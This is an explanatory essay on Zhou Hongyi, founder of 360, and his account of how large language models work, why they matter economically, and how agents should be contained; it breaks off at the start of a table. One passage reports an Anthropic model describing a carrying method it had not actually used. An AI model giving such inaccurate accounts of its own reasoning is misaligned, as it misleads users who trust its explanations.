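# Zhou Hongyi's account of what large language models are and why they matter

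## Zhou Hongyi, 360 and the arrival of ChatGPT in China

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese internet security company 360, believes a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) encodes and understands human knowledge, and is closer to a new species than to software. He thinks such models matter because they can supply intelligence to every industry, as power stations supply electricity, and so begin a new industrial revolution. He concludes that people who refuse to use them will fall behind, that China has to build its own, and that everyone will have to guard against systems that act in ways nobody intended.

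Zhou had set out most of these ideas by the spring of 2023. That March, he told a government-organised forum that models would be "power plants", with data as their coal (China Banking News, 2023). In May he presented GPT as an AI that "re-encodes and stores all knowledge", in the wording of China Daily's *360 Security Group founder*. He used the word "species" later, in TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI* ("Zhou Hongyi on AI"), a long interview from October 2026. GPT is the American company OpenAI's name for its own series of models, but Zhou often uses it for any similar model.

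### An entrepreneur with an audience

Zhou, who turned 56 in October 2026, belongs to the first generation of Chinese internet founders. In 1998 he started 3721, a Chinese-language keyword search service. He sold it to Yahoo in 2004 and ran Yahoo's China business for a time. In 2005 he co-founded Qihoo 360, now usually called 360, which grew through its antivirus software and later added a web browser and an app store. He still runs it. According to 360 Security Technology's *关于补选董事及董事会专门委员会委员的公告* (2026), a set of stock-exchange notices from April, he was chairman and general manager. He owned 5.35% of the shares directly, but he also controlled the votes of a much larger block owned by a holding company in liquidation, which gave him 52.45% of the votes.

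Zhou also sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body, whose members submit policy proposals each March. In 2023 he called for open-source large-model projects and closer work between technology companies and research institutions in his submission, according to Jiemian News' *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech*. In November 2024 he became chair of the World Internet Conference's new committee on AI. Ren and Yang (2024) noted in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* that he was the only businessperson elected to such a post.

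Zhou is also a showman who wears red in public, posts on the social network Weibo and appears in videos. Headlines in *周鸿祎*, the news site DoNews' running index of stories about him, include a talk at Harvard and the auction of his used Maybach, which started at 600 yuan and drew a winning bid of 9.9 million yuan. In September 2025 he and Luo Yonghao, another entrepreneur with a large following, discussed bosses becoming influencers. According to DoNews' one-line summary, Zhou recommended building an online audience to prepare the market for products, but warned that the attention can turn against the person who attracts it. His advice suggests one reason a chief executive might explain AI to the public.

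### The scramble of early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had more than 100 million monthly users, according to Wenhui Daily (2023). According to Gordon (2023), OpenAI did not offer the service in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the Chinese government blocked the website and reportedly told Tencent and Alibaba not to provide access. Matsakis (2023), in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, still described a "frenzy" in which the shares of Chinese AI companies soared. KrASIA reported in *Alibaba, Tencent, and Baidu join the ChatGPT rush* that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, NetEase and JD.com all announced plans for similar services in a single week.

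The big companies mostly had plans. At the end of February, Wenhui Daily found them somewhat unprepared: Alibaba was testing a chatbot among its own staff, Baidu was promising one for March, and the speech-technology company iFlytek was aiming for May. Baidu went first, launching Ernie Bot on 16 March. Its shares dropped, and Taylor (2023), in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*, put the loss in market value at $3 billion. Shan and Chua (2023) observed in *The ChatGPT Rush Hastens China’s Race in Artificial Intelligence* that by early May almost every major Chinese technology company had announced a product like ChatGPT.

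People in the industry also disagreed about how big an advance ChatGPT was. Some saw a leap that made Chinese work look poor, while others thought Chinese companies already had the underlying technology. Zhang Cheng, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Wenhui Daily that OpenAI had published a paper on a very similar system, InstructGPT, in March 2022, and that ChatGPT had simply brought the technique to the public. Zhou partly agreed with both sides. He treated ChatGPT as a real break with earlier AI, but in February he also said that the gap between Chinese companies and Microsoft or Google was smaller than people imagined (Shi, 2023, *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*).

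Zhou, a seller of antivirus software, became one of the main people explaining ChatGPT in China. This was probably partly because millions of people were hearing about a product they could not legally open, so there was an audience for someone who would describe it in plain words. Timing also helped. The press carried his first main remarks on 23 February, nine days before the annual political sessions began, and a month later he had a slot at the China Development Forum, where officials meet business leaders. His security work gave him a reason to discuss ChatGPT even without a chatbot of his own, because hackers were already showing that it could write phishing e-mails. Unlike Baidu's executives, he had no product to defend until the end of March, so he could talk about the technology in general.

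### How a model learns, and what makes it an agent

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. According to Wenhui Daily, OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many as the first.

Training begins with a huge collection of text, which engineers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that might come next. A training program then looks up the token that really does come next and computes an error from the probability *p* that the model gave it:

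error = −ln *p*

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9. If it had given 0.8, the error would be about 0.2. The program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process on other stretches of text an enormous number of times. Nobody enters the fact about Paris. The model holds whatever it learns about France, grammar or anything else in its parameters, because settings that capture such things improve its predictions. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

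The resulting model is good at continuing text but not at being helpful. Given a question, it may continue with three more, since many web pages look like that. Developers therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. For ChatGPT, people ranked alternative answers, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and developers used its scores as the reward, adjusting the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *人工智能大模型* (2023), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, identifies this step as what ChatGPT added to GPT-3. Developers now also use rewards that a computer can check without human judges, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. This stage matters to Zhou because his later warnings rely on the idea that a system trained by reward picks up whatever behaviour earns the reward.

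An agent is a model with tools. In the TMTPost interview, Zhou calls the model the brain and the agent the hands and feet. A surrounding program reads the model's output. When the output contains a request in an agreed format, such as to search the web, run code or send a message, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model continues from there, perhaps with another request, and the loop runs until the task is done. The model's parameters need not change, but its mistakes, which could previously only mislead a reader, can now delete a file or operate a machine.

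### What 360 has to gain

Zhou's account makes several of the things his company sells more attractive. Morningstar's *360 Security Technology Inc* lists security products, internet advertising, value-added services and smart hardware. The brokerage analyst Lian (2026), in *AI赋能全业务布局，安全龙头迎成长新拐点*, treats advertising as the base of the business and AI services as a fast-growing part of the value-added segment. 360 isn't a rich company by the standards of the AI industry. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in 6.3 billion yuan and made a net profit of 324 million, after a loss in the same months of 2025, according to 360 Security Technology's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026).

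360 also does not seem to have anticipated ChatGPT. In May 2022 its shareholders approved a new plan for the proceeds of a 2020 share issue, which had raised only about half of what the original projects required. The allotment for an AI research centre fell from 1.16 billion yuan to 178 million, while the one for a cybersecurity research centre rose from 515 million to 2.34 billion, according to the company's April 2026 notices. 360 may have paid for AI work out of other funds.

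Ten months later, on 29 March 2023, Zhou demonstrated a chatbot at a security conference, where it got a football question wrong. Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Demonstrates Self-developed AI Language Model* reports that he told the audience it was a prototype and not a product launch. The next day 360's shares rose by as much as 10%, the most the exchange allows, and closed 2.4% up at 16.85 yuan, according to Yicai Global (2023). One day's trading is weak evidence, and most of the gain had gone by the close, but it shows that investors were willing to bet on 360's chatbot before it was a product.

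On 13 June, 360 launched a fuller version, 360 Zhinao 4.0 (roughly "smart brain"). According to Lv (2023), in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*, Zhou said at the event that Chinese models had caught up with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Zhou, who by then had a Chinese model of his own to sell, also took back his earlier remark that ChatGPT was two years ahead of them, and 360's shares closed 5.49% higher, as Li noted in *360 releases Smart Brain*. The shares later fell, and Lian's report of April 2026 gives a closing price of 10.99 yuan, about a third below the close on the day after the prototype.

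360's strategy changed in the meantime. In November 2024 Zhou was recommending specialised models, which a company can make by further training a fairly small general model on data from one industry, and 360 was selling them to government offices, police forces and factories. Lian dates 360's "All in Agent" strategy to 2025, and in August 2026 Zhou wrote to all staff to extend it. According to TMTPost's summary of the interview, by October he had decided that 360 would compete in agent platforms and AI security but not in base models, the large general models that others build on. He added that 360 did not need a leading role as long as it survived.

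The interest is most direct in security. Zhou told China Daily (2024) that traditional defences could not cope with AI-enhanced attacks and that only AI could counter them. At 360's conference in June 2026, he warned that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that finds software flaws by itself, had made the industry's old remedies useless. In the same speech, he launched 360's answer to it. Yicai's *周鸿祎呼吁网安行业尽快形成AI漏洞发现、自动化防御和智能体安全体系* (2026) reported that he made a similar case at a forum in Tianjin that September.

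Having a stake in the subject doesn't make Zhou wrong, and some of what he has said went against his interest, such as calling his own prototype unfinished or leaving base models to others. But he gains from both enthusiasm and alarm about models, so his confidence in either direction isn't evidence by itself.

### The talks and the record of them

These are the main occasions, with a source for each. The March 2024 entry comes from *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*, 360's own digest of press interviews.

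| Date | Occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2023 | Press report of his remarks on ChatGPT | Shi |
| 25 March 2023 | China Development Forum | China Banking News |
| 29 March 2023 | Digital Security Development Forum | Pandaily |
| May 2023 | World Intelligence Congress | China Daily |
| 13 June 2023 | Launch of 360 Zhinao 4.0 | Lv |
| March 2024 | Interviews at the annual political sessions | 360 |
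| April 2024 | Talk at Harvard | DoNews |
| 31 July 2024 | Interview in Beijing | China Daily |
| November 2024 | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Ren and Yang |
| September 2025 | Conversation with Luo Yonghao | DoNews |
| 24 June 2026 | ISC.AI 2026, 360's security conference | Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业，“旧药方”失灵* (2026) |
| 2 September 2026 | Cyberspace security forum, Tianjin | Yicai |
| 14 October 2026 | Publication of the long interview | TMTPost |

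Zhou's words often reach the reader second-hand. Shi's article is a short English version of a report by the Chinese outlet The Paper, so its wording has passed through two newsrooms and a translation. Adminso's *Dialogue with Zhou Hongyi*, in which he calls himself a "GPT evangelist", is a translated repost of someone else's interview.

Company publicity needs more careful reading. The Caijing article on the June 2026 conference ends with a notice that it is corporate promotional material and that readers should check it for themselves. According to the article, 360's new system found 3,432 software flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest may be real, but the article's only source for them is 360.

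The long interviews are the best material because Zhou has room in them to give reasons. Ren and Yang printed questions and answers at length. TMTPost spoke with him for almost two hours, but its editors made cuts without marking them, and the statement about base models is their paraphrase, in the introduction. It is therefore much safer to attribute to Zhou a claim he repeats to different outlets over several years than a vivid line that appears once.

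## What a large language model is, in Zhou's account

Zhou's account starts with how a model handles knowledge. In February 2023, Shi reports, he said that earlier AI neither understood nor encoded knowledge and only matched keywords to existing answers, whereas ChatGPT answered flexibly. Shi doesn't quote him saying outright that ChatGPT understands knowledge, though the contrast implies it. By May he was claiming that GPT encodes "all knowledge". *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC* (Ma, 2023) only paraphrases this claim, so "all" may not be Zhou's word.

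### Encoding without a list of answers

Keyword matching is a fair description of an old customer-service bot. Somebody types in a list of questions and answers, and the program searches each customer's message for a word such as "refund", so a customer who writes "I want my money back" may get no answer.

A large model has no such list. In *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么* (2025) ("What large language models such as ChatGPT actually got right"), the linguist Yuan Yulin explains the alternative with an example from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Suppose someone asks who James's wife is. An older kind of program would hold records, such as "Colin's father is James" and "Colin's mother is Victoria", and rules for combining them. A neural network turns "James" and "wife" each into a list of numbers, which Hinton calls features. These features interact to produce the features the answer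 should have, and the network picks the name that fits them best. That should be Victoria, but the network can pick the wrong person.

Zhou's contrast oversimplifies the history. Hinton had built a small neural language model by 1985, according to Yuan, so the idea of storing knowledge in parameters is decades older than ChatGPT. OpenAI's achievement was mostly to make it work at an enormous scale.

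Encoding does help explain a puzzle that Zhou raised. In Zhang and Yang's *环球时报专访AI业内人士* (2023), a set of Global Times interviews, he wondered how OpenAI had got from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 with only 100,000 training questions when other companies had used millions and done worse (the figures are his). One plausible answer is that OpenAI's model had already encoded most of its knowledge by predicting text, and the questions mainly trained it in how to reply. The other companies may have been adding questions to models that had encoded less knowledge.

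### Prediction as compression

Zhou reportedly said "encode", which could mean only that information goes into the model. AI researchers often make the stronger claim that a model compresses its training text. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, so a model that predicts a text better can be used to compress it into fewer bits.

Imagine two computers with identical copies of a model, one of which wants to send the other a text. Both can calculate the same probabilities for the next token, so the sender only has to transmit enough information to settle which token really came. For a token to which the model gave probability *p*, the ideal cost is

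bits = −log₂ *p*

A word with a predicted probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit to encode, one with 0.9 takes about 0.15, and one with 0.01 takes about 6.6. (Nobody can send 0.15 of a bit by itself, but over a long text a good coding scheme gets very close to the total.) The number of bits is the training error −ln *p* divided by 0.69, so the two differ only in their units. When training raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.8, the number of bits needed for that word falls from 5.6 to 0.3. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains a compressor.

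The receiving computer can rebuild the text perfectly because the sender transmits whatever information the model fails to predict. A chatbot has no sender to correct it and must rely on its parameters, which are far too small to hold all its training text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, realistic figures for a small model in 2025. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 16 gigabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, the text takes up 144 terabytes, or 9,000 times as much. Ordinary file compression shrinks English text by a factor of three or four.

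So the parameters can hold only a lossy version of the text, and "all knowledge" can't be literally true. They mostly keep what is useful across many documents. For example, a model could use a lot of its capacity to memorise the million sums of two whole numbers below 1,000, or it could find a method of adding, which is much shorter and also works on sums that the training text left out. This is the main reason to think compression might lead to something like understanding.

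Zhou's own figures also support this, if they are right. In May 2025 he said that 360's models of 7 to 70 billion parameters kept more than 70% of the ability of conventional models at 1% to 10% of the size, according to Huanqiu's *周鸿祎清华论坛谈AI发展趋势* (2025). The article doesn't name the test behind the 70%. But if ability shrinks so much more slowly than size, it can't depend mainly on how many facts a model can store.

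### Does compression amount to understanding?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thinks it does if the compression is good enough. Yuan summarises the argument Sutskever made in several talks in 2023. Text is a projection of the world, because people wrote it in response to things that happened to them. A network that only had to learn statistical patterns in text would still come to represent the process that produced the text, because that process makes the patterns predictable. Sutskever gave a more technical version at Berkeley. The ideal compressor for some data is the shortest program that can generate it, and training can be thought of as searching the network's parameters for an approximation to that program. Larger networks can approximate it more closely.

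The writer Ted Chiang had made the opposing case that February in the essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. He describes a photocopier whose lossy compression stored similar labels only once, so its copy of a floor plan was legible but wrongly showed the same area for three rooms. Chiang thinks ChatGPT's paraphrases mislead people in a related way. A student who puts an idea in her own words has usually understood it, so when ChatGPT paraphrases sources it can't quote, readers assume it has understood them too.

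Chiang and Sutskever disagree less than it might seem. Chiang grants that the best way to compress a lot of arithmetic is to learn arithmetic. He argued that GPT-3 hadn't learned it, since its accuracy fell sharply on longer numbers. Researchers can check whether a given model has learned the method or just stored a blurry copy of the examples.

One way is to look inside the model, as Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic did with the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "Texas" became active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced those features with features for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was combining two facts, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced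 "Sacramento".

They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. So training had produced a method, as Sutskever would expect, though an odd one. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

Other experiments have found world models that are much less coherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen, Rambachan and colleagues trained a model on the turn-by-turn directions of New York taxi rides. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its routes contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Good predictions evidently don't guarantee a coherent world model, at least in a small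 model trained on one task.

Yuan reports a similar dispute over a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had to predict how actions such as boiling water would change a simulated world. Its predictions were correct about 60% of the time. Yann LeCun, a leading critic of the idea that language models can reach general intelligence, took this as support for his view that a world model has to be a separate thing. Someone replied online that scoring 60% without special training already made GPT-4 a world model to some extent. I don't see how the number alone could settle this, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

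Yuan sides with Sutskever and Hinton, and uses a simple test to show how much can be learned from text. He took the first 500 sentences containing the Chinese word for "table" in a standard collection and picked out 33. From these, a reader can learn what tables are made of, how large they are, that people eat and write at them, that dogs wait underneath for crumbs, and that a vase breaks when someone knocks it over. A model reads vastly more than 33 sentences, though Yuan concedes that what it builds from text is approximate and sometimes distorted, like the shadows in Plato's cave.

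Yuan discusses an essay by Li Fei-Fei and John Etchemendy, which argues that text can't supply sensation. A person who says "I'm hungry" is reporting a bodily state, while a model that produces the same words is completing a sequence. Yuan mostly agrees, but compares the model to someone blind from birth who has learned from conversation that grass is green. In *Will Philosophers Be Replaced*, the philosopher Wu Chengcheng makes a different argument, based on the work of Edmund Husserl. Wu argues that ChatGPT's difficulty is building a world model that can develop and flow in time, and that training on masses of data is a defensible way to attempt it.

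Whether models understand depends on what "understand" means. Hinton told an interviewer in 2024 that models understand in the sense of forming complex internal representations of a concept, but not in the way people do. Zhou's contrast with keyword matching needs only the first sense, and the evidence supports him on that, though it doesn't show that the representations are complete or consistent. There is also no settled theory of why the models work. In *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, Jian Li of Tsinghua University calls recent theoretical results exciting but "still not so satisfying".

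### Why models make things up

When asked how many goals Lionel Messi had scored for Argentina, 360's prototype of March 2023 answered "100". The correct figure was 102, according to Yicai Global, which didn't give a cause for the error. The mistake looks like the blurring of detail that lossy storage would produce, though no earlier training text could have contained the right answer, because Messi had reached 102 only that morning, Beijing time, by scoring three times against Curaçao. His total before the match was 99, so the prototype's answer wasn't simply out of date either.

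In the interview reposted by Adminso, Zhou called such errors flaws that more training and user feedback could fix, but also a sign of intelligence, since the ability to invent stories separates humans from other apes. He thought vague knowledge was fine for entertainment but a serious problem in law or healthcare. He proposed checking answers with a search engine, which would also supply news from after the end of training. In October 2026, he told TMTPost that a hallucination occurs when a model's randomness turns out badly.

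Randomness can't be the whole explanation. A program usually picks each token by a weighted draw, so the same question can get different answers. But a developer can turn the draw off and always take the most likely token. If the model assigns a higher probability to "100" than to "102", it will then output "100" every time. The more basic problem is that the model calculates a plausible continuation whether or not its parameters contain the fact. Yuan even says that everything a model produces is a hallucination, and that most of these hallucinations happen to be correct.

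Search helps, but it also introduces errors. Yuan describes OpenAI's 2024 demonstration of its search product, SearchGPT, in which a user asked about music festivals in Boone, North Carolina, in August. The summary listed one as running from 29 July to 16 August, but the organisers said it ran from 29 June to 27 July, so anyone relying on the answer would have missed it.

In the Global Times interviews, Bi Qi, chief expert at China Telecom, drew a harsher conclusion from the same failings. He argued that ChatGPT confidently talked nonsense because it couldn't reason from causes to effects, and that it was still just one of humanity's many tools. That was a reasonable view in May 2023, but developers soon improved the ability he thought was missing.

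### Fast and slow thinking

By January 2025 Zhou thought that question-and-answer models like GPT were close to their limit, according to Huanqiu's *周鸿祎西安交大校友会演讲* (2025). He expected the next advances to come from "slow thinking", a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished quick, intuitive judgements from deliberate reasoning. In Zhou's version, fast thinking is answering from memorised knowledge, and slow thinking is working through a problem in steps. Developers train models to think slowly with reinforcement learning. The model writes out intermediate steps, which become part of its input, so it can build on them or detect a mistake before it answers.

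Yuan cites OpenAI's o1, an early model of this type, which scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o. A difference in stored facts can't easily explain that gap. The result counts against Bi's view of what such systems can do. It also means Zhou's original picture of encoded knowledge was incomplete, because what a model can do depends partly on how long it works on a problem.

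Zhou gave most of the credit to DeepSeek-R1, a free Chinese model with a published method, though he acknowledged that o1 came first. He told an audience at Tsinghua that R1 and models like GPT-4o were "not the same species" (Gu, 2025, *周鸿祎受邀到清华授课 解读DeepSeek如何重塑全球AI格局*). He also thought that users trusted R1 more because it displayed its reasoning. The Anthropic experiment on addition is a reason to be cautious about that trust, since the model described a method it hadn't used.

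### A new species, or software?

Zhou's view of agents also developed. In the January 2025 speech he compared a model to a brain in a culture vessel, to which an agent adds perception, tools and memory. In May he expected agents to change from tools into digital employees and partners. By June 2026, according to TMTPost's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* (2026), he was saying that most people made a basic mistake in treating agents as software or tools, because an agent is "a new species".

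That October, he defended the word "species" with an analogy: people consist of atoms, but nobody would call a person an atom, because people have thoughts. In the same way, he told TMTPost, a model or an agent is a species because it computes with probabilities rather than certainty.

Zhou grants in his analogy that models are made of software, and they are. A model is a file of numbers that an ordinary program reads and multiplies. Using probability doesn't distinguish models from other software, since weather simulations and card games also use random numbers. Models also differ from a biological species, which reproduces and inherits traits, because companies decide which models to copy, retrain or delete. Zhou had also used "species" in 2025 to describe the difference between two language models, which suggests that he means something like "a new kind of thing".

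Zhou made a better argument in his June talk. A company that buys accounting software expects it to do the same job a year later, but an agent that learns may have changed by then without anyone telling the customer how. Programmers also can't learn why an agent did something by reading its code, because training set the parameters and no one wrote the rules. Zhou compared an open-ended agent, which is given a goal and decides how to reach it, to an employee with unlimited permissions who ignores the rules.

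360 spent half a year trying to make a safe version of OpenClaw, an open-ended agent that Chinese users call "the lobster", and gave up because it couldn't predict what the agent would do next. The company instead ran more controllable agents on isolated virtual machines and authorised each tool they could use. Both are standard ways of containing software. 360 also distinguishes open-ended agents from workflow agents, which follow steps set by people and use a small fraction of the tokens. "Software" still describes workflow agents fairly well. Even if "species" is the wrong word for an agent, Zhou's warning becomes more useful the more the agent chooses its own steps.

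## Why Zhou compares large models to an industrial revolution

In early 2023, technology executives were comparing ChatGPT with the most successful products they knew. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, called AI like ChatGPT "every bit as important as the PC, as the internet" (Mollman, *Bill Gates says A.I. like ChatGPT is ‘every bit as important’*, 2023). In February, ETCentric's *Nvidia Chief Suggests ChatGPT Marks an AI Inflection Point* (2023) reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called it an "iPhone moment" for AI, a phrase he repeated in a March keynote (BigDATAwire, 2023). Days later, on 25 March, Zhou went further, telling the China Development Forum that GPT was "a new industrial revolution" and mattered more than the invention of the internet or the iPhone, according to China Banking News.

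Huang's comparison to the iPhone implies less than Zhou's to an industrial revolution. The iPhone opened a market in which Apple sold the phone and other companies sold apps for it, and it changed how people spent their time. But it barely changed how a steel mill made steel, whereas an industrial revolution changes how people produce almost everything. A huge number of users would be enough to justify Huang's comparison, but Zhou's also requires companies in many industries to produce more with the same amount of work.

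Zhou expected this to take time. In an interview apparently from 2024, which the broker uSMART reposted as *人工智能革命才剛剛開始！*, he compared AI to the internet in 1995, when Netscape's browser was new and Google didn't exist. By his count, steam took centuries to spread, electricity about one century and the internet thirty years, and he expected AI to take five to ten years. On that timetable, the evidence from 2026 comes from fairly early in the revolution.

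### Coal, power plants and customers

Zhou's argument starts with data, which he calls coal. Most organisations have a lot of it that ordinary software can't use. For example, a manufacturer may have ten years of repair reports in which engineers described the same fault in fifty different ways. A database can't easily identify all the reports of that fault, but a large model can, because it has encoded enough knowledge to recognise different descriptions of the same thing. Zhou made the general point in May 2023, when he said models would turn vast amounts of previously unusable data into useful insights, according to China Daily.

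Zhou compares the model to a power plant that turns this coal into something every industry can use. He thinks it also gives ordinary people abilities that used to require training or a professional team. He therefore expected every industry, company and person to have a customised GPT, and every Chinese city and government department to have its own model. In July 2023 he added that models could not drive a revolution until they had entered households and businesses everywhere, and that they would become as common as databases (Gao, 2023, *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity*).

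The comparison with electricity is useful but fails in two ways. First, somebody often has to check a model's answers, which takes up some of the time the model saved, while a factory owner doesn't have to check the electricity. Second, a few large power plants can serve a whole country because they supply the same current to everyone. If every company needs its own model, Zhou is describing something closer to each company running its own generator.

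### From general models to specialised ones and agents

By July 2023, Zhou was recommending that companies train several smaller models on their own data and run them privately. In his speech that month, he listed the problems companies had with public models: they contained little knowledge about any particular industry, could leak confidential data, produced untrustworthy content and cost a lot to train and run.

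In April 2024 Zhou told a Harvard audience that a company would have dozens of specialised models, each for a specific problem. *Key Takeaways from Zhou Hongyi's Speech at the 27th Harvard China Forum*, 360 Tech Engineering's own summary, reports his argument that computers started "the real industrial revolution" when they entered millions of homes and businesses. He thought models had to become cheap enough to do the same, and said specialisation could cut the cost from hundreds of millions of yuan to between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand. He also advised entrepreneurs to find a task on which AI could improve efficiency tenfold or cut costs tenfold before training a model for it.

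That November, Zhou admitted that general models had excited him the year before, but said he now realised they had only "undergraduate-level capabilities" (Zheng, 2024, *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path*). He thought only giants such as Alibaba and Baidu should follow OpenAI. Other Chinese companies, he said, could draw on the country's wide range of industries to build specialised models, which customers could run on just one or two graphics cards. His examples of successful specialisation were all Google's, including AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

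This was sensible advice for a company with little money and a narrow problem, and it also suited 360, which sold such models. But a strong counterexample later came from Zhou's own field. At Harvard he had said that 360's security model was far better than GPT-4 at specialist security work. In June 2026 he told his security conference that Anthropic had built Mythos to understand and write code, and that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws in bulk had emerged unexpectedly. He concluded that the makers of large models would "mercilessly" kill off traditional security companies, TMTPost reported.

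He compared these companies to makers of chewing gum, which Chinese shoppers used to buy with their change at the supermarket till. When shoppers began paying by phone, they no longer got change, and gum sales fell sharply. The comparison illustrates well how a technology can disrupt an industry it wasn't aimed at, but it also weakens his case for specialised models. If a general model can overtake the specialists in security by getting better at code, the same could happen in other fields. Specialised models would still have the advantages of private data and low running costs.

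Zhou had meanwhile turned to agents. In June 2025 he said that a model used as a tool might raise efficiency by only 30% or 50%, whereas agents could carry out complex work under a person's direction. He compared a model to a quiz contestant who answers fluently but can't break a practical job into steps, even one as simple as frying an egg. He also claimed that start-ups with 20 or 30 people could now do work that once took 200 or 300, according to Huanqiu's *周鸿祎达沃斯谈AI创业* (2025). The next month he applied his existing strategy to the new product by recommending specialised agents over general ones, as 360 Tech Engineering's *Why Specialized AI Agents Will Outpace General Ones* records.

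### Who loses a job

In March 2023, Zhou didn't expect AI to cause severe unemployment soon, because it couldn't yet replace human decision-making, emotions, imagination and creativity. He thought the people at risk were those who didn't ask questions or use large models, and he expected training AI to become a popular profession.

His conclusion was much the same in June 2026, but his reason had changed. DoNews' *周鸿祎：AI不能完全取代人* (2026) reports him saying that companies would still need people to assess the work of agents, correct it and clean up when it went wrong. He said the employees who lost their jobs would be those who couldn't use AI. I think this is a better reason, since it can remain true even if AI becomes very creative, but it leaves open how many people a company will need for the cleaning up.

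Some of Zhou's other statements suggest that the number could be small. If 25 people can do the work of 250, employment holds up only if customers want ten times as much of that work or the other 225 people find other work. In October 2026 he told TMTPost that an "AI native" business is one in which AI completes a whole cycle of work without depending on people. That is hard to reconcile with his statement in June that agents can't work without people.

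He came closer to the difficulty that September, when he responded to Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027. Kuai Keji's *周鸿祎谈马斯克最疯狂的预言* (2026) reports that Zhou strongly agreed with Professor Sun Liming, who feared that the new wealth would not reach ordinary people and that they would lose the sense of worth they get from work. Zhou thought the central issue was who owned the best AI. He favoured open-source models so that a few giant companies couldn't keep the gains for themselves. Free access to a model may help someone start a business, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a wage.

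Chinese evidence from October 2026 partly supports him. Zhu Yonghua (2026), in *无论AI怎么发展，就业都必须“友好”*, describes a ShanghaiTech University study of several hundred million job advertisements, which found that AI was reorganising tasks more than eliminating occupations. For Java programmers, AI had taken over basic code, while system design and handling failures had become more valuable. The jobs under pressure were entry-level office jobs paying 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month, where newcomers used to learn their trade. This is a problem for Zhou's advice, because a graduate can use AI very well and still not find a first job.

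Science and Technology Daily's *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”* (2026) cites much more alarming figures from a Tsinghua University report, including an AI "replacement rate" of 87% for junior programmers. The article doesn't explain how Tsinghua calculated the rate, which shouldn't be read as the share of programmers who have lost their jobs. But the Chinese government is worried enough that the State Council's general office has called for slowing the replacement of workers by AI. It also wants officials to assess the effect on employment before approving AI projects that could cause large job losses.

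### Wen Yi's objection

In July 2023, Wen Yi, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, rejected talk of a new industrial revolution. According to Antai College of Economics and Management's *Wen Yi* (2023), he counts three so far. In the first, machines replaced manual labour in making consumer goods such as textiles. In the second, machines began to make machines and materials. In the third, information technology began to replace mental labour. ChatGPT also replaces mental labour, so he considers it a milestone of the third revolution rather than the start of a fourth.

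Part of this is a dispute about labels. Zhou could accept Wen's scheme and reply that the third revolution has barely started, since computers before ChatGPT replaced only the most routine mental work. But Wen also thinks each revolution grows out of the markets the last one created, over a long period and along with major changes in energy, transport and communication. In his view, even an impressive invention can't start a revolution without businesses that can apply it and customers who will pay for it.

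Economists have a more testable idea, the general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined it in *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995) as a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes it worthwhile for industries that use it to innovate too. Steam power and electricity are standard examples. Large models clearly keep improving, and people use them in many kinds of jobs. The third condition is harder to check because it depends on what companies change after they adopt the technology.

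Computers pass the test too, so passing it wouldn't settle the argument with Wen. To justify Zhou's claim that GPT matters more than the internet, models would eventually have to raise productivity more than computers and the internet did. In the United States, labour productivity grew more than one percentage point a year faster during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004 than in the two decades before.

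### What companies have gained so far

Adoption has been fast. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the companies were using AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years. That would be slightly less than half a percentage point a year, a useful gain but much smaller than the gains during the computer boom.

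Studies of particular jobs give mixed results:

| Study | Who took part | Result with AI |
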